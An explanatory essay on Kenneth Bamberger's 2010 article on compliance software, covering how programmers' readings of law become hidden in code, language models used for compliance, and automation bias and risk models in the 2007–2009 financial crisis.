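# Kenneth Bamberger's "Technologies of Compliance": automated risk management and its oversight

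## Why firms turned to software to comply with risk rules

"Technologies of Compliance: Risk and Regulation in a Digital Age" is a 2010 *Texas Law Review* article by the American law professor Kenneth A. Bamberger. It is about the software that companies use to meet legal duties to identify and control their own risks. Bamberger concluded that decisions firms reach through such software largely fail to meet the standards of accountability, effectiveness and legitimacy that public law sets for anyone who exercises power on the government's behalf. Caroline Bradley reviewed the article in November 2009 for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new scholarship. In her summary, programmers end up interpreting the law, regulators cannot see them do it, and the resulting risk management systems create risk themselves.

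Bamberger teaches administrative law, which governs how government agencies make decisions, at the University of California, Berkeley. He practised at a Washington law firm before he began teaching, and was an assistant professor at Berkeley when the article appeared. Hebrew University's profile, *Kenneth A. Bamberger*, describes him as an expert on law and technology and on corporate compliance.

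### From commands to judgment

Demand for this software follows from a change in how governments regulate. A traditional regulation tells a company what to do, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney, and an inspector can check compliance. In *Regulation as Delegation*, Bamberger (2006) explained why regulators moved away from this approach when regulating risk. A firm's risks come from many factors acting together and differ from one firm to the next, and the firm knows far more about them than any official does. A detailed rule covers the few factors its drafters could write down and draws attention away from the rest. Bamberger cited Carol Heimer's work on a clinic for newborns, where a rule imposed extra administrative burdens if a baby died before thirty days. Staff focused on keeping babies alive for thirty days, and long-term survival did not change.

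So regulators began to set a broad goal and let each firm decide how to meet it. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American capital markets, told investment advisers who vote their clients' shares to adopt procedures "reasonably designed" to serve those clients' interests. It refused to supply even a list of approved procedures, saying that advisers vary too much. Two larger regimes show how much this approach can leave for firms to decide.

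Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are checks that keep error and fraud out of the accounts, such as a second signature on a large payment or a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The statute doesn't list the controls a company must have, so management decides which accounts carry a serious risk of misstatement, which checks would catch one, how to test those checks, and whether a failed check is serious enough to disclose.

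In 2004, banking supervisors from the major economies reached an agreement on bank capital called Basel II. Capital is roughly the owners' money that can absorb a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Under the supervisors' first accord, in 1988, a bank had to hold $8 million in capital against a $100 million loan to almost any company, however risky. Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, recounts that the supervisors later let banks use their own models to measure risk because banks had become too complex for outsiders to measure. This change began with trading losses in 1996, and Basel II extended it to loans and operational failures.

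For loans, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Under the advanced version of the rules, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of that the bank would lose. The agreement's formula turns these estimates into a capital requirement. Suppose a bank expects to lose 45 per cent of a $100 million corporate loan if the borrower defaults, and the loan has two and a half years to run. The bank must hold more than $7 million of capital if it puts the chance of default at 1 per cent, but roughly $4 million if it puts the chance at a quarter of 1 per cent. Although the supervisor approves the method, the bank's own estimate has a large effect on the minimum capital it is legally required to hold.

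Nobody rates a hundred thousand loans by hand, or tests several hundred accounting controls at forty subsidiaries with a clipboard.

### One control, from the statute to the report

The products that firms bought for this work are called GRC systems, for "governance, risk and compliance". Hardy and Leonard (2011), in *Governance, risk and compliance (GRC)*, reviewed the literature on them and found that some writers used the label for a single tool, others for a platform that joins many tools, and others for a management philosophy. The functions these writers list are fairly consistent, though. The software stores the firm's policies, assesses risks, tests whether controls work, tracks the repair of those that don't, and displays the results on a dashboard.

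Suppose a company wants to stop its staff from paying fake suppliers, and its legal duty comes from section 404. A finance officer turns that duty into a written control that forbids anyone to both add a supplier to the payment system and approve a payment to that supplier. A programmer then turns the control into a software rule that compares the user name on each new supplier record with the user name on every payment approval of the past ninety days and flags any match.

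Each night the system pulls both sets of records from the accounting software. One night it finds a match, opens a case and alerts the finance manager. The manager learns that a clerk was covering for a colleague on leave, confirms that the supplier exists, cancels one of the clerk's two permissions and signs off the case. The system stores the signature and the date. At the end of the quarter, the control appears on a dashboard as one of several hundred green lights, and the chief financial officer relies on the total when management reports that its controls work.

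The statute does not specify user names or ninety days. Somebody chose both, and the alert will never go off for a clerk who borrows a colleague's password.

A bank's capital calculation goes through much the same stages, but it uses a risk model instead of the supplier rule and ends with a capital ratio. Many buyers value the record-keeping as much as the testing. Before these platforms existed, much of the work was done in spreadsheets, email and shared drives and took enormous manual effort, according to the industry analysts at GRC 2020. A reviewer working that way could check only a sample of payments. Built In's *Automate Your Governance, Risk and Compliance Processes* points out that current systems can test all of them.

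### Why firms bought

Legal pressure first led firms to turn to software. In *The science of compliance*, Morrison suggested that technology vendors were relieved when Sarbanes-Oxley passed during a downturn, because the Act practically guaranteed spending on their products. Davidson, in an article also called *The science of compliance*, reported that companies often gave Sarbanes-Oxley projects more generous budgets than Basel II projects. He attributed this to the threat the Act posed to chief executives and finance chiefs.

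American securities law adds a subtler incentive. If an employee of a brokerage breaks the law, the SEC can charge the firm with failing to supervise. According to Fanto's *Dashboard Compliance* (2016), the defence requires the firm to have had procedures and a system that could reasonably be expected to prevent the violation, to have given that system adequate staff and resources, and to have put it into effect. A dated log of alerts and signatures is useful evidence on each point, so a firm has reason to want the log whether or not the alerts make it any safer.

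Firms also turned to software to work faster and save money. Fanto writes that compliance officers have always used technology, partly to keep pace with the business side of their own firms. Companies had tended to form a separate team for each law, such as one of healthcare lawyers and another of banking lawyers, and each team bought its own software. In *The Nimble Approach to Compliance*, a post on a Microsoft blog, Jinnett argued that shared systems would cost less overall and help firms meet shorter reporting deadlines.

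Software did not clearly lower the cost of compliance. According to figures from the consultancy Hackett Group, published in the trade magazine Baseline, the median cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley rose from 0.074 per cent of revenue in 2003 to 0.094 per cent in 2005. For a company with revenue of $1 billion, that is a rise from $740,000 to $940,000 a year. Baseline concluded that information technology had not slowed the increase, though one cannot tell from these figures what firms would have spent without it. The magazine also cited the research firm Gartner, which found compliance spending spread across 18 types of product. Hardy and Leonard reported in 2011 that few enterprises had managed to integrate their GRC activities at all, and asked whether GRC was a fashion or a marketing ploy.

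That seems too harsh a verdict on the software itself. Testing every payment is better than testing thirty, and Fanto's review of industry reports and enforcement cases found that the technology was making compliance officers more productive. Bamberger did not want firms to give it up either. His complaint was about who makes the decisions inside such systems and who can check them. The reforms Bradley describes in Jotwell would have regulators and firms work together on better risk management systems, with more transparency and more room for human judgment.

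### Firms as holders of public power

That complaint rests on a premise from *Regulation as Delegation*. Congress routinely passes vague statutes and leaves agencies to fill in the details, which lawyers call delegation. Bamberger observed that agencies had begun to do the same with companies. For example, an agency that orders a firm to keep customer data reasonably secure leaves the firm to decide what "reasonably secure" means.

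Fines and inspections depend on everyone knowing what a rule requires, so they are much less effective when the rule tells firms to use their judgment. It makes little sense to speak of complying with such an instruction. Bamberger also thought that regulators misunderstood how companies go wrong. They saw a firm either as an "amoral calculator" that obeys when obedience is profitable or as a "good apple" that wants to obey and needs clear rules. Both views treat the firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, a company's decisions come out of routines designed for efficiency, and those routines can screen out the information about unusual risks that a regulator cares about. An honest firm can therefore misjudge its risks badly. Bamberger cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose leaders included two Nobel-winning economists and which systematically underestimated its risks.

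Administrative law already addressed the problem of judgment, at least for agencies. An agency that makes a rule must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its choice in light of contrary evidence. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the reasoning fails. In 2006 Bamberger drew three values from this body of law: decisions should be rational, responsive to public goals and open to review by others. By 2010 he was asking whether software was accountable, effective and legitimate. For the ninety-day rule at the invented company, accountability depends on whether an outsider could find out who picked ninety days and why, effectiveness on whether the rule catches fraud, and legitimacy on whether the person who picked it had any authority to settle what section 404 demands.

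The analogy is open to challenge, since every taxpayer interprets the tax code and nobody expects taxpayers to publish their reasoning and invite comments. Bamberger would have to reply that the answer depends on how much the law leaves open, and he did limit his claim in that way. He accepted that where a regulator can specify and measure an outcome, ordinary enforcement may be enough and the firm's inner workings hardly matter. Penalties still have a role in either case. The analogy holds best for Basel II, where a bank's own estimates help set its legal minimum. Weber, who studied that arrangement, also concluded that it lacked democratic legitimacy and left supervisors open to capture by the banks. Section 404 fits less well, because the auditor also examines the controls and false accounts sometimes come to light.

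### Code as regulation before 2010

Lawyers had been writing about software as a kind of regulation for more than a decade. *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution* (Cohen, 2021) traces the field to two works. Joel Reidenberg's "Lex Informatica" (*Texas Law Review*, 1998) looked at how governments could build public rules into the technical standards of computer networks. Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) made the simpler and more famous claim that code constrains people much as walls and speed bumps do.

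Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, thought the comparison with architecture incomplete. Unlike architects, programmers can build almost anything they can describe precisely, and the program then runs without further human decisions. He concluded that software works by hard rules and handles loose standards badly, that the people it governs may be unable to tell where its limits lie, and that it can fail suddenly. His test cases were online markets and the locks publishers put on digital music and films.

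Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examined the government's own computer systems, which by then were cutting off welfare benefits and flagging travellers as security threats. She found that programmers routinely changed the substance of rules when translating them into code, and that officials at hearings tended to presume the computer was right.

Bamberger studied software that private companies use to make themselves comply with the law, which these writers had not addressed. Citron could appeal to constitutional guarantees of notice and a hearing because the programmers she wrote about worked for the government. That argument does not extend to a bank's programmers, who work for a private company. A regulator who receives the bank's capital ratio sees only the result of many choices made by other people.

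## How programmers' readings of the law become hidden in software

Those choices begin with reading the law. In Bamberger's account, as Bradley describes it in Jotwell, several kinds of experts each handle part of the translation into code, and they communicate imperfectly. As a result, the rules applied to a worker or a borrower can differ from the ones the regulator issued. Bamberger was mainly interested in financial risk, but a small rule about wages is an easier example to follow.

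### From a standard to a line of code

American employers have long rounded workers' clock-in and clock-out times. The Department of Labor accepts rounding to the nearest five minutes, tenth of an hour or quarter of an hour, as long as workers are still paid in the long run for all the time they work. *When Timekeeping Software Undermines Compliance* (Tippett, Alexander and Eigen, 2017) lists this among the rules that timekeeping programs have to apply. The condition that workers receive full pay is a standard, which means it sets an outcome and leaves the employer to work out how to reach it.

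Suppose a retailer wants software to round workers' clock times. Its lawyer reads the regulation and advises that quarter-hour rounding is lawful if it averages out. The regulation doesn't specify a period over which the minutes must balance, so the lawyer must pick one or leave the point open. An analyst then turns the advice into a list of software requirements. The list includes rounding each clock time to the nearest quarter-hour but omits checking that the rounding averages out, because that check concerns a year of payroll and nobody has worked out how to test it. The programmer writes the rounding function and decides whatever the list left open, such as what happens when a worker forgets to clock out. At the end of the week, a payroll clerk sees only the rounded total of forty hours and pays the worker for that amount.

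If the store also disciplines anyone who clocks in late, workers will come early to be safe. A worker who clocks in at 8:53 and starts work loses seven minutes when the program rounds to 9:00. Clocking in at 9:07 would gain a worker seven minutes but also bring a warning, so few people do it. At $10 an hour over 200 days, losing seven minutes a day costs a worker about $233 a year, though nobody in the chain intended to underpay anyone. The retailer is fictional, but Tippett and colleagues argue that rounding in real products can reduce pay when it interacts with attendance rules.

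Bradley reports Bamberger's point that regulators' preference for principles has no effect if the implementation "turns principles into rules". Software brings back the kind of detailed rule that regulators had moved away from, now written by a vendor's employees. Fixed rules do ensure that two workers who clock in at the same minute get the same pay, and they let employers run payroll without a lawyer. But the software leaves out the proviso, which the Department of Labor included for a reason.

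Few people are in a position to notice how programmers have read the law. The clerk has no reason to suspect a round number, and Bradley writes that managers may not fully understand how the programs they use have modified the law. An inspector who asks for time records receives the records the software produced. Tippett and colleagues found that when the American government uses algorithms to look for wage violations, it examines employers' data and pays little attention to the programs that generate it.

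This is why Bamberger thought the arrangement failed the tests of accountability, effectiveness and legitimacy. Nobody published the retailer's rounding rule for comment or gave reasons for dropping the proviso, and the rule deprives workers of pay that the regulation protects. The people who decided what the regulation meant were, in a phrase Bradley quotes from Bamberger, "private third-parties invisible to regulators". Anyone with the original clock times can calculate the missing $233 in wages, but no outsider can do a similar calculation when a bank's programmers decide how to treat a missing default record.

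### Unpaid breaks

A vendor usually translates a law into software once and then sells that translation to many customers, as Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, pointed out in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* (2019). She used a hypothetical to show how this can multiply a mistake. In her example, a timekeeping program deducts two 15-minute breaks a day from the hours of workers who work through them, as their supervisors expect. Each worker loses 100 hours of pay over 200 working days. At $10 an hour, that is $1,000 a year, about 6 per cent of a minimum-wage worker's pay. If the mistake affects 10 million workers, they lose a total of $10 billion a year.

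Morse assumed that the deduction was illegal. It would probably be illegal even if the workers had rested, because federal law presumes that breaks of five to twenty minutes count as working time. An employer may, however, deduct meal periods automatically if workers have a way to report a meal they missed. A programmer who builds a single setting called "deduct breaks" therefore treats short breaks and meal periods alike, although the law distinguishes between them.

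Nobody has measured a loss of $10 billion, but Tippett and colleagues did examine what thirteen timekeeping programs can do, including those of the large vendors Kronos and ADP. They relied on the makers' websites and on demonstration and training videos on YouTube. They didn't install the programs because licences were expensive and the terms of the free trials appeared to rule out research. Eigen had also spent years reviewing such systems, including as an expert witness for both workers and employers.

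The programs differed most in how they handled corrections. Many let a supervisor change a worker's recorded hours directly, and the changed timecard then went to payroll without returning to the worker. Others let a supervisor only approve or reject a timecard, so the worker had to make any change. Direct editing has legitimate uses, such as fixing a forgotten clock-out, but it also gives a supervisor with a tight budget an easy way to remove overtime. One program offered a command to replace all of a worker's clock times with the scheduled ones.

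A training video showed a menu of reasons for editing a timecard, including "unapproved - early punch". An employer may discipline someone for working unapproved overtime but must still pay for it, so a supervisor who cut hours for that reason would most likely be breaking the law. The menu presented a disciplinary rule as a rule about pay. Tippett and colleagues, though specialists, could not tell whether the vendor or the customer had written the menu and so made the legal judgment. This supports Bamberger's complaint about opacity.

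The study also complicates his account. Programs that block direct editing exist largely because the Department of Defense audits its contractors' labour records, and its audit manual advises against letting supervisors responsible for a budget change workers' recorded time. The Department of Labor's record-keeping rules were written in the 1980s for paper records. One vendor, BigTime, charged an extra $5 per user per month for a version that met the defence guidelines. So vendors could build stricter software and did so when a regulator asked for it. Much of the trouble here came from weak demand for strict software rather than from programmers misreading the law.

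The researchers looked at the software's features but did not observe workplaces, so they could not say how often supervisors misuse those features or how much pay workers lose. They also could not always distinguish a program's default settings from those a customer had chosen.

### An experiment with a bankruptcy statute

To study how misreadings of the law get into code, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, recorded fifteen teams as they turned part of the American bankruptcy statute into a web tool. The 25 participants were 19 computer scientists, mostly students with some industry experience, and six law students in their second or third year. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. Every team finished within the five hours allowed.

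Bankruptcy cancels many of a person's debts, but the excerpt listed three exceptions: debts from fraud or theft, child support and alimony, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". The tool had to ask a user some questions and predict whether the exceptions applied. Courts agree that each debt needs separate assessment, but they differ on how to determine "undue hardship". Most federal courts of appeals use a three-part test, and others weigh all the circumstances.

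Only two of the fifteen tools handled the settled part of the law correctly. Some computer scientists concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in a university. Others thought that no one who had ever paid child support could file for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support. A user who also had student loans would never have learned that the loans might be cancelled.

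Teams with a law student did little better than teams without one. One of the six teams with a law student got the structure right, compared with one of the nine without. With so few teams, the experiment cannot rule out that lawyers help a good deal on average, but it does show how a team with a lawyer can fail. The law students generally understood the statute, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave their partners often left out what should happen to someone with two kinds of debt. The programmers then treated these documents as final. When one law student objected to how the tool behaved, the programmer answered, "if there's a problem, the problem's with the questions". In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. These failures closely resemble the imperfect communication between experts that Bradley describes.

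None of the teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six of the nine simply asked users whether they faced undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the phrase out and treated all student debt as permanent. The law students all saw the ambiguity, and five of the six resolved it with a stricter test than courts apply. Several replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although many courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One team's tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges have allowed debtors a television or a pet.

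So the people who knew the law best did the most to turn a principle into a rule, because they believed that a computer needs sharp categories. Escher and colleagues saw them abandon legal reasoning that did not supply such categories. Bamberger's emphasis on programmers therefore looks too narrow, since anyone who writes for a computer, including the firm's own lawyers, faces the same pressure to turn standards into rules.

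Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists would have let court clerks use their tools to decide real cases, but none of the law students would. Unlike the other teams, the mixed team that got the structure right had a law student who asked how the program's files fitted together and ended up writing instructions in a form close to code, and a programmer who kept asking about the cases.

The programmers were students working for an afternoon. Escher and colleagues say that this setting resembles non-profit projects and weekend coding events more than large commercial development, and they warn against extending the results to firms with long timelines and professional testing. The error rate of thirteen in fifteen is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a bank or at Kronos, which has sold payroll software for decades. The way the errors arose is more likely to apply to large firms, because they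 also pass legal advice to programmers in written requirements.

### Do people do any better?

Compliance officers were interpreting the law out of regulators' sight long before the work was automated. A memo in a filing cabinet is no more visible to a regulator than a line of code, and two officers at the same firm may read a rule in opposite ways. Software would add nothing new if Bamberger's complaint were only that private people settle the meaning of public law in private.

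Software can spread one misreading of the law to many firms. If a vendor misreads the rule on breaks, its software can underpay the staff of every customer, whereas an officer's misreading affects only one employer. This matters less for systems that a firm tailors to itself, such as the ninety-day check on supplier payments, though Morse expects sellers to make many of the legal decisions centrally even for customised products. Shared software can also make mistakes easier to fix, since one correction to the vendor's code can repair them everywhere.

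A person can also answer questions about how they interpreted the law. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argued that automating legal work merely moves responsibility from lawyers and officials to the people who write the code. He wanted particular people to take responsibility for each interpretation and explain it. This is a fair demand, but it also applies to the memo in the filing cabinet. Few people record the reasons for their own hunches, whereas a firm could meet much of the demand by recording who approved each rule in its software and why.

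Defenders of software can also point out that code, unlike a compliance officer's judgment, is open to inspection and testing. Escher and colleagues themselves relied on this when they invented debtors with different combinations of debts, ran them through all fifteen tools and found that thirteen were faulty. They could not have tested a lawyer's judgment as precisely. Timekeeping programs can also keep better evidence than their screens suggest. Tippett and colleagues found that some preserve the original clock times even when an edit appears to overwrite them.

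But an outsider needs access, and vendors often keep their code secret. Tippett's team felt unable even to use a free trial. A tester also needs to know the right answer independently. All fifteen teams tested their tools before handing them in, and thirteen missed the fault because they were checking the program against their own misreading. Tests work well where the law is settled and the tester did not write the requirements. They are much less useful for unsettled law such as "undue hardship", where courts disagree about the answer and regulators rely most on firms' judgment.

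### When a language model reads the law

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read statutes and write code, so they could take over the handover between lawyer and programmer at which many of the student teams failed. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predicted that as AI advances, it would do a growing share of compliance work cheaply. Their examples include following changes in the law, filing reports, corresponding with regulators and translating legal requirements into changes to a firm's internal procedures. People would still do some of the work, such as tests that need a person's input, and AI could not shorten waiting periods fixed by law. O'Keefe and Frazier are mainly interested in the cost of regulation, but they expect AI to do the translation that worried Bamberger.

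Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, built a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5 turns each article of a law into a short program. The program checks first whether the article applies to a case and then whether the party complied. A second language model grades the program from 0 to 5 on five points, including whether it follows the article's logic, and sends it back for revision up to ten times. For each new case, the system breaks the program's conditions into questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. A much smaller model answers these questions from the case record, and the program uses the answers to determine the result.

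The researchers scored the system by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a system misses real violations or reports false ones. It scored 90.7 on the European Union's AI Act, 61.2 on the Union's data protection regulation and 55.3 on South Korea's privacy law, where the test cases came from 406 real decisions by the Korean regulator. It outscored every other method in the comparison on all three laws. The small model scored 29.4 on the Korean cases when asked about them directly. The system found 80 per cent of the Korean violations, but that figure and its F1 score together imply that more than half of the violations it reported in those cases were false alarms.

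On two American tests scored by simple accuracy, the full system got 92.0 per cent right on a telemarketing rule and 82.7 per cent on tax law. The small model alone scored 44.6 and 40.3 per cent. The best general-purpose models in the comparison came within 1.5 points of the full system on both tests, which means much of the benefit came from giving a weak model a strong model's reading of the law. Newer models would probably score higher.

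Code-as-Auditor can also catch mistakes that are hard to notice in a fluent answer. Korean law requires a company to tell people about a data breach "without delay". In one case, a company notified them soon after it received the results of an investigation, and GPT-5 on its own misread the case. Code-as-Auditor correctly counted the delay from four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach. Unlike a programmer's unrecorded guess, this reasoning is written in a program and a checklist, so an outsider who obtains them can see when the system considers the delay to have begun.

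The pressure to turn principles into rules remains, this time by design, because the verifier marks a program down if its conditions are vague or do not allow a yes-or-no answer. Extra rounds of checking eventually lowered the score on the Korean law, which fell by 16.3 points between ten rounds and fourteen. Kim and colleagues blame overly deductive reasoning that drifted away from the facts of real cases. They also say that their verifier certifies that a procedure is well formed, not that the code preserves the meaning of the statute. The student teams' tests had the same gap, because they checked the tools against the teams' own understanding of the law.

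So language models reduce miscommunication between lawyers and programmers, but they do not settle who decides what an open standard means. In 2019, Pasquale could assume that a person had written the code and could answer for it. If a model writes the code, the responsible person is whoever accepted it, perhaps a compliance officer who saw a perfect score from the verifier and checked nothing else.

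The answer matters more if the law rewards firms for using such tools. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a firm that properly uses an approved compliance system might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. They would deny this protection to firms that give the system misleading information, and they want regulators to be confident that it works in practice. They also propose that some AI regulations take effect only once an official finds that a good enough tool exists. Their sample clause, for a law covering certain AI models, requires a tool with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent each and a price of at most $10,000 per evaluation.

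Approval would bring the tool before a regulator, which addresses part of Bamberger's complaint. But an error rate of 1 per cent has to be measured against a set of right answers, and choosing those answers for a phrase like "undue hardship" is itself an interpretation of the law. A firm with a presumption of compliance would have little reason to ask whether the law requires more than the tool does. The interpretation built into the tool would work much like a regulation, but the public would have had no chance to comment on it if the agency approved the tool on its error rate alone.

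## How automated risk systems skew judgment and spread error

A program can encode the law correctly and still mislead its users. In the abstract of "Technologies of Compliance", Bamberger wrote that automated risk systems hide how uncertain the underlying hazards are and encourage an "automation bias" in which self-interest overrides sound judgment. He also thought that such problems played a critical role in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Banks' risk models are a useful case for examining his claims because they reduce thousands of investments to one figure that managers and supervisors act on.

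### A precise figure for an uncertain risk

Large banks relied heavily in their trading on a figure called value at risk, or VaR. It is a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. American supervisors asked for a ten-day period and a probability of 99 per cent.

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of bonds. The standard deviation of their daily returns, a measure of how widely the returns vary, is 0.5 per cent, or $5 million. If returns average zero and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the bank will lose more than 2.326 standard deviations on only one day in 100. Its value at risk (VaR) at that threshold is 2.326 times $5 million, or about $11.6 million.

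If the market becomes four times as volatile, the standard deviation rises to 2 per cent and the VaR to about $46.5 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that two or three times a year. Under the old model, a loss of that size is a 9.3-standard-deviation event that should occur about once in 140 billion billion days. The bank will lose more than the original $11.6 million on about 28 days in every 100.

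A model estimates volatility from past prices, and somebody has to choose how many days of prices to use. Say the turbulence has lasted 20 trading days after several calm years. A model that gives equal weight to each of the past 250 days gives a VaR of about $17 million, and one that uses 1,000 days gives about $13 million. A 20-day window would give roughly the right answer, but after a month of calm it would no longer include any of the turbulence. Each window is defensible, but a manager who sees only the final figure cannot tell that a different choice would have tripled it.

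Real banks ran into this problem before the crisis. *Anticipating the Unthinkable* (Fanto, 2009) reports that their models sometimes drew on data from a period of unusually low volatility. Dan Borge, the main designer of the first bank-wide risk management system, described an earlier case to the trade magazine *Treasury & Risk*. Around 1980, his team had just built a model of interest-rate risk from historical Treasury rates when Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker changed monetary policy, and rates began to move far more than the model allowed for.

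Some securities had hardly any historical data. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) are securities backed by pools of other debts, and before the crisis banks had begun building CDOs out of other CDOs. Fanto reports that risk managers sometimes assessed such products with data on ordinary corporate debt. Many models also assumed that gains and losses were symmetrical, which made very large losses look rarer than they were.

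These problems were known. Fanto cites Emanuel Derman, a former head of quantitative risk strategies at Goldman Sachs, who considered financial models useful but thought that even their creators should be sceptical of them. The harm depends on whether the people who receive a model's figures are sceptical too.

### Why people defer to the figure

Zerilli's *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* defines automation bias as deference to a system's outputs so strong that the operator overlooks or ignores evidence that the system is failing. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to problems. Some students had a computer that was usually right about when to act. When the computer failed to flag a problem that the gauges showed,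 these students caught it 59 per cent of the time, while students without a computer caught 97 per cent of the same problems. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the supposed AI rating was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

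Neither experiment involved a bank, where a system's errors are easier to catch in some ways and harder in others. A risk manager has more time than a pilot and can ask colleagues for a second opinion. But the students had reliable gauges and the radiologists had the image itself, whereas a manager who doubts a VaR figure may have to wait months to learn whether it was too low. The studies therefore make Bamberger's claim about deference believable but don't show how much deference harms banks.

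Skitka and her colleagues also found, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. So how much staff defer to automated systems depends partly on what their organisation holds them accountable for. Fanto doubts that the board committees overseeing risk at financial firms were critical enough. Members may have been content to rely on the experts, and high profits gave them little reason to ask questions.

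Some people also had a reason to prefer a low figure. A trading desk might sell insurance against a market crash, collecting a small fee on most days and losing $200 million on one day in 1,000. Because that loss is rarer than one day in 100, a 99 per cent VaR doesn't reflect it. The crash comes about once every four years on average, so the traders can expect to collect several annual bonuses first. A manager who shares in the bonuses has little reason to ask for another measure. Borge told Treasury & Risk that people could use a model to hide risk from management or shareholders, and that some of the misuse before the crisis may have been deliberate.

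In these arguments, "bias" means people's tendency to trust the machine too much or to favour the answer that suits them. Later writers on algorithms more often use the word for discrimination, as when a lending program rejects applicants of one race more often than equally creditworthy applicants of another. The two problems can occur separately, since a VaR figure can be far too low without treating anyone unequally, and a lending program can discriminate even if staff check every decision it makes.

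Later work on compliance connects the two concerns. Packin (2018), in *Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule*, draws on Bamberger's account of programmers who alter the law, and adds that secret code can hide discriminatory results until the harm becomes visible. *Automating the Risk of Bias* argues that including more women in AI development would reduce developers' cognitive biases, such as overconfidence, and so lower the risk of biased algorithms.

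### The financial crisis

During a long period of low interest rates, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Banks pooled the mortgages and sold securities backed by the payments. When prices fell and borrowers defaulted, investors began to doubt other similarly built securities and sold those too. Banks could no longer tell which of their trading partners were solvent, so they became reluctant to lend to one another.

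Bamberger blamed the technology for part of this. The models made the danger look measurable, the people using them had reasons to accept the results, and the systems were too opaque for outsiders to correct. Other accounts support his view of the regulators. In her review for Jotwell, Bradley points to Britain's official Turner Review, which found that regulators had gone along with the market's excessive reliance on complex mathematical models. Fanto adds that American supervisors did not look critically at the data, models or scenarios that firms used. When they found flaws, they often accepted management's assurance that the firm would fix them eventually.

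The American law professor Erik Gerding reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Code, Crash, and Open Source* (2009). He argued that regulators had outsourced the regulation of financial risk to the industry's own models. He called them a "new financial code" because they governed how risk passed from consumers to banks and then to investors. Weber later borrowed the phrase for his study of bank capital.

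Bamberger focused on what happens inside a firm when software shapes its staff's decisions, and he applied the argument to risks well beyond finance. Gerding looked at the whole chain of finance and gave models a larger part in creating the danger. In his account, models made it possible to sell complex loans to consumers and to turn those loans into securities. If he is right, better judgment inside each bank would have helped, but regulators would still have depended on private models to keep the whole financial system safe.

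The timing limits how much of the crisis can be traced to regulation that relied on models. In the United States, Basel II let banks use internal models for loans only from 2009, on a transitional basis, which Fanto notes was largely after the crisis. But banks had used models of trading risk to calculate their required capital since the 1990s, and in 2004 the SEC began a programme that let the largest investment banks use their own models too. Five banks took part. By the end of September 2008, JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

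That record is less damning than it looks, because banks could get into trouble under either system. Citigroup also needed government capital, and its loans were still subject to the older rules with fixed requirements.

### Models or managers?

Borge had more reason than most to defend the models, but he accepted that they had given banks false confidence. He still thought the main problem was flawed judgment. Banks paid people for short-term earnings or sales volume, and model builders communicated poorly with decision-makers. On this view, banks with the same bonuses would have made much the same bets without the software.

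The best evidence for this view concerns stress tests, which estimate what would happen to a firm if something specific went badly wrong. Fanto reports that many firms did not test for a serious fall in house prices, although respected economists had warned of a housing bubble. Gunter Löffler, a finance scholar whose 2008 working paper Fanto cites, carried out the analysis that banks could have done in 2005. It produced a scenario worse than the decline that had occurred by 2008. Löffler concluded that either risk managers had not done their job or business managers had not listened to them. Fanto also cites evidence that firms which did better in the crisis had questioned their models' results and weighed them against other information.

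If firms with similar tools fared differently, the tools cannot be the whole explanation. This evidence weakens Bamberger's case less than it might seem to, because he argued that software makes bad incentives easier to follow, not that it is the only cause. A banker who wants to buy more mortgage securities can more easily persuade a committee with a low VaR figure than with a hunch. Fanto suggests that the models may also have displaced stress tests, which require experience and imagination.

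Many financial crises predate computers. Alex Pollock, a former head of the Federal Home Loan Bank of Chicago, told Treasury & Risk that every speculative bubble coincides with a run-up in borrowing, and that any system will crash if borrowing gets high enough. The case against software is strongest for products such as CDOs built from other CDOs, which would have been very hard to price and sell without models. The evidence does not support giving software a "critical role" in the crisis as a whole, since nobody has shown that banks with the same incentives and cruder tools would have borrowed less.

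### How one firm's error becomes everyone's

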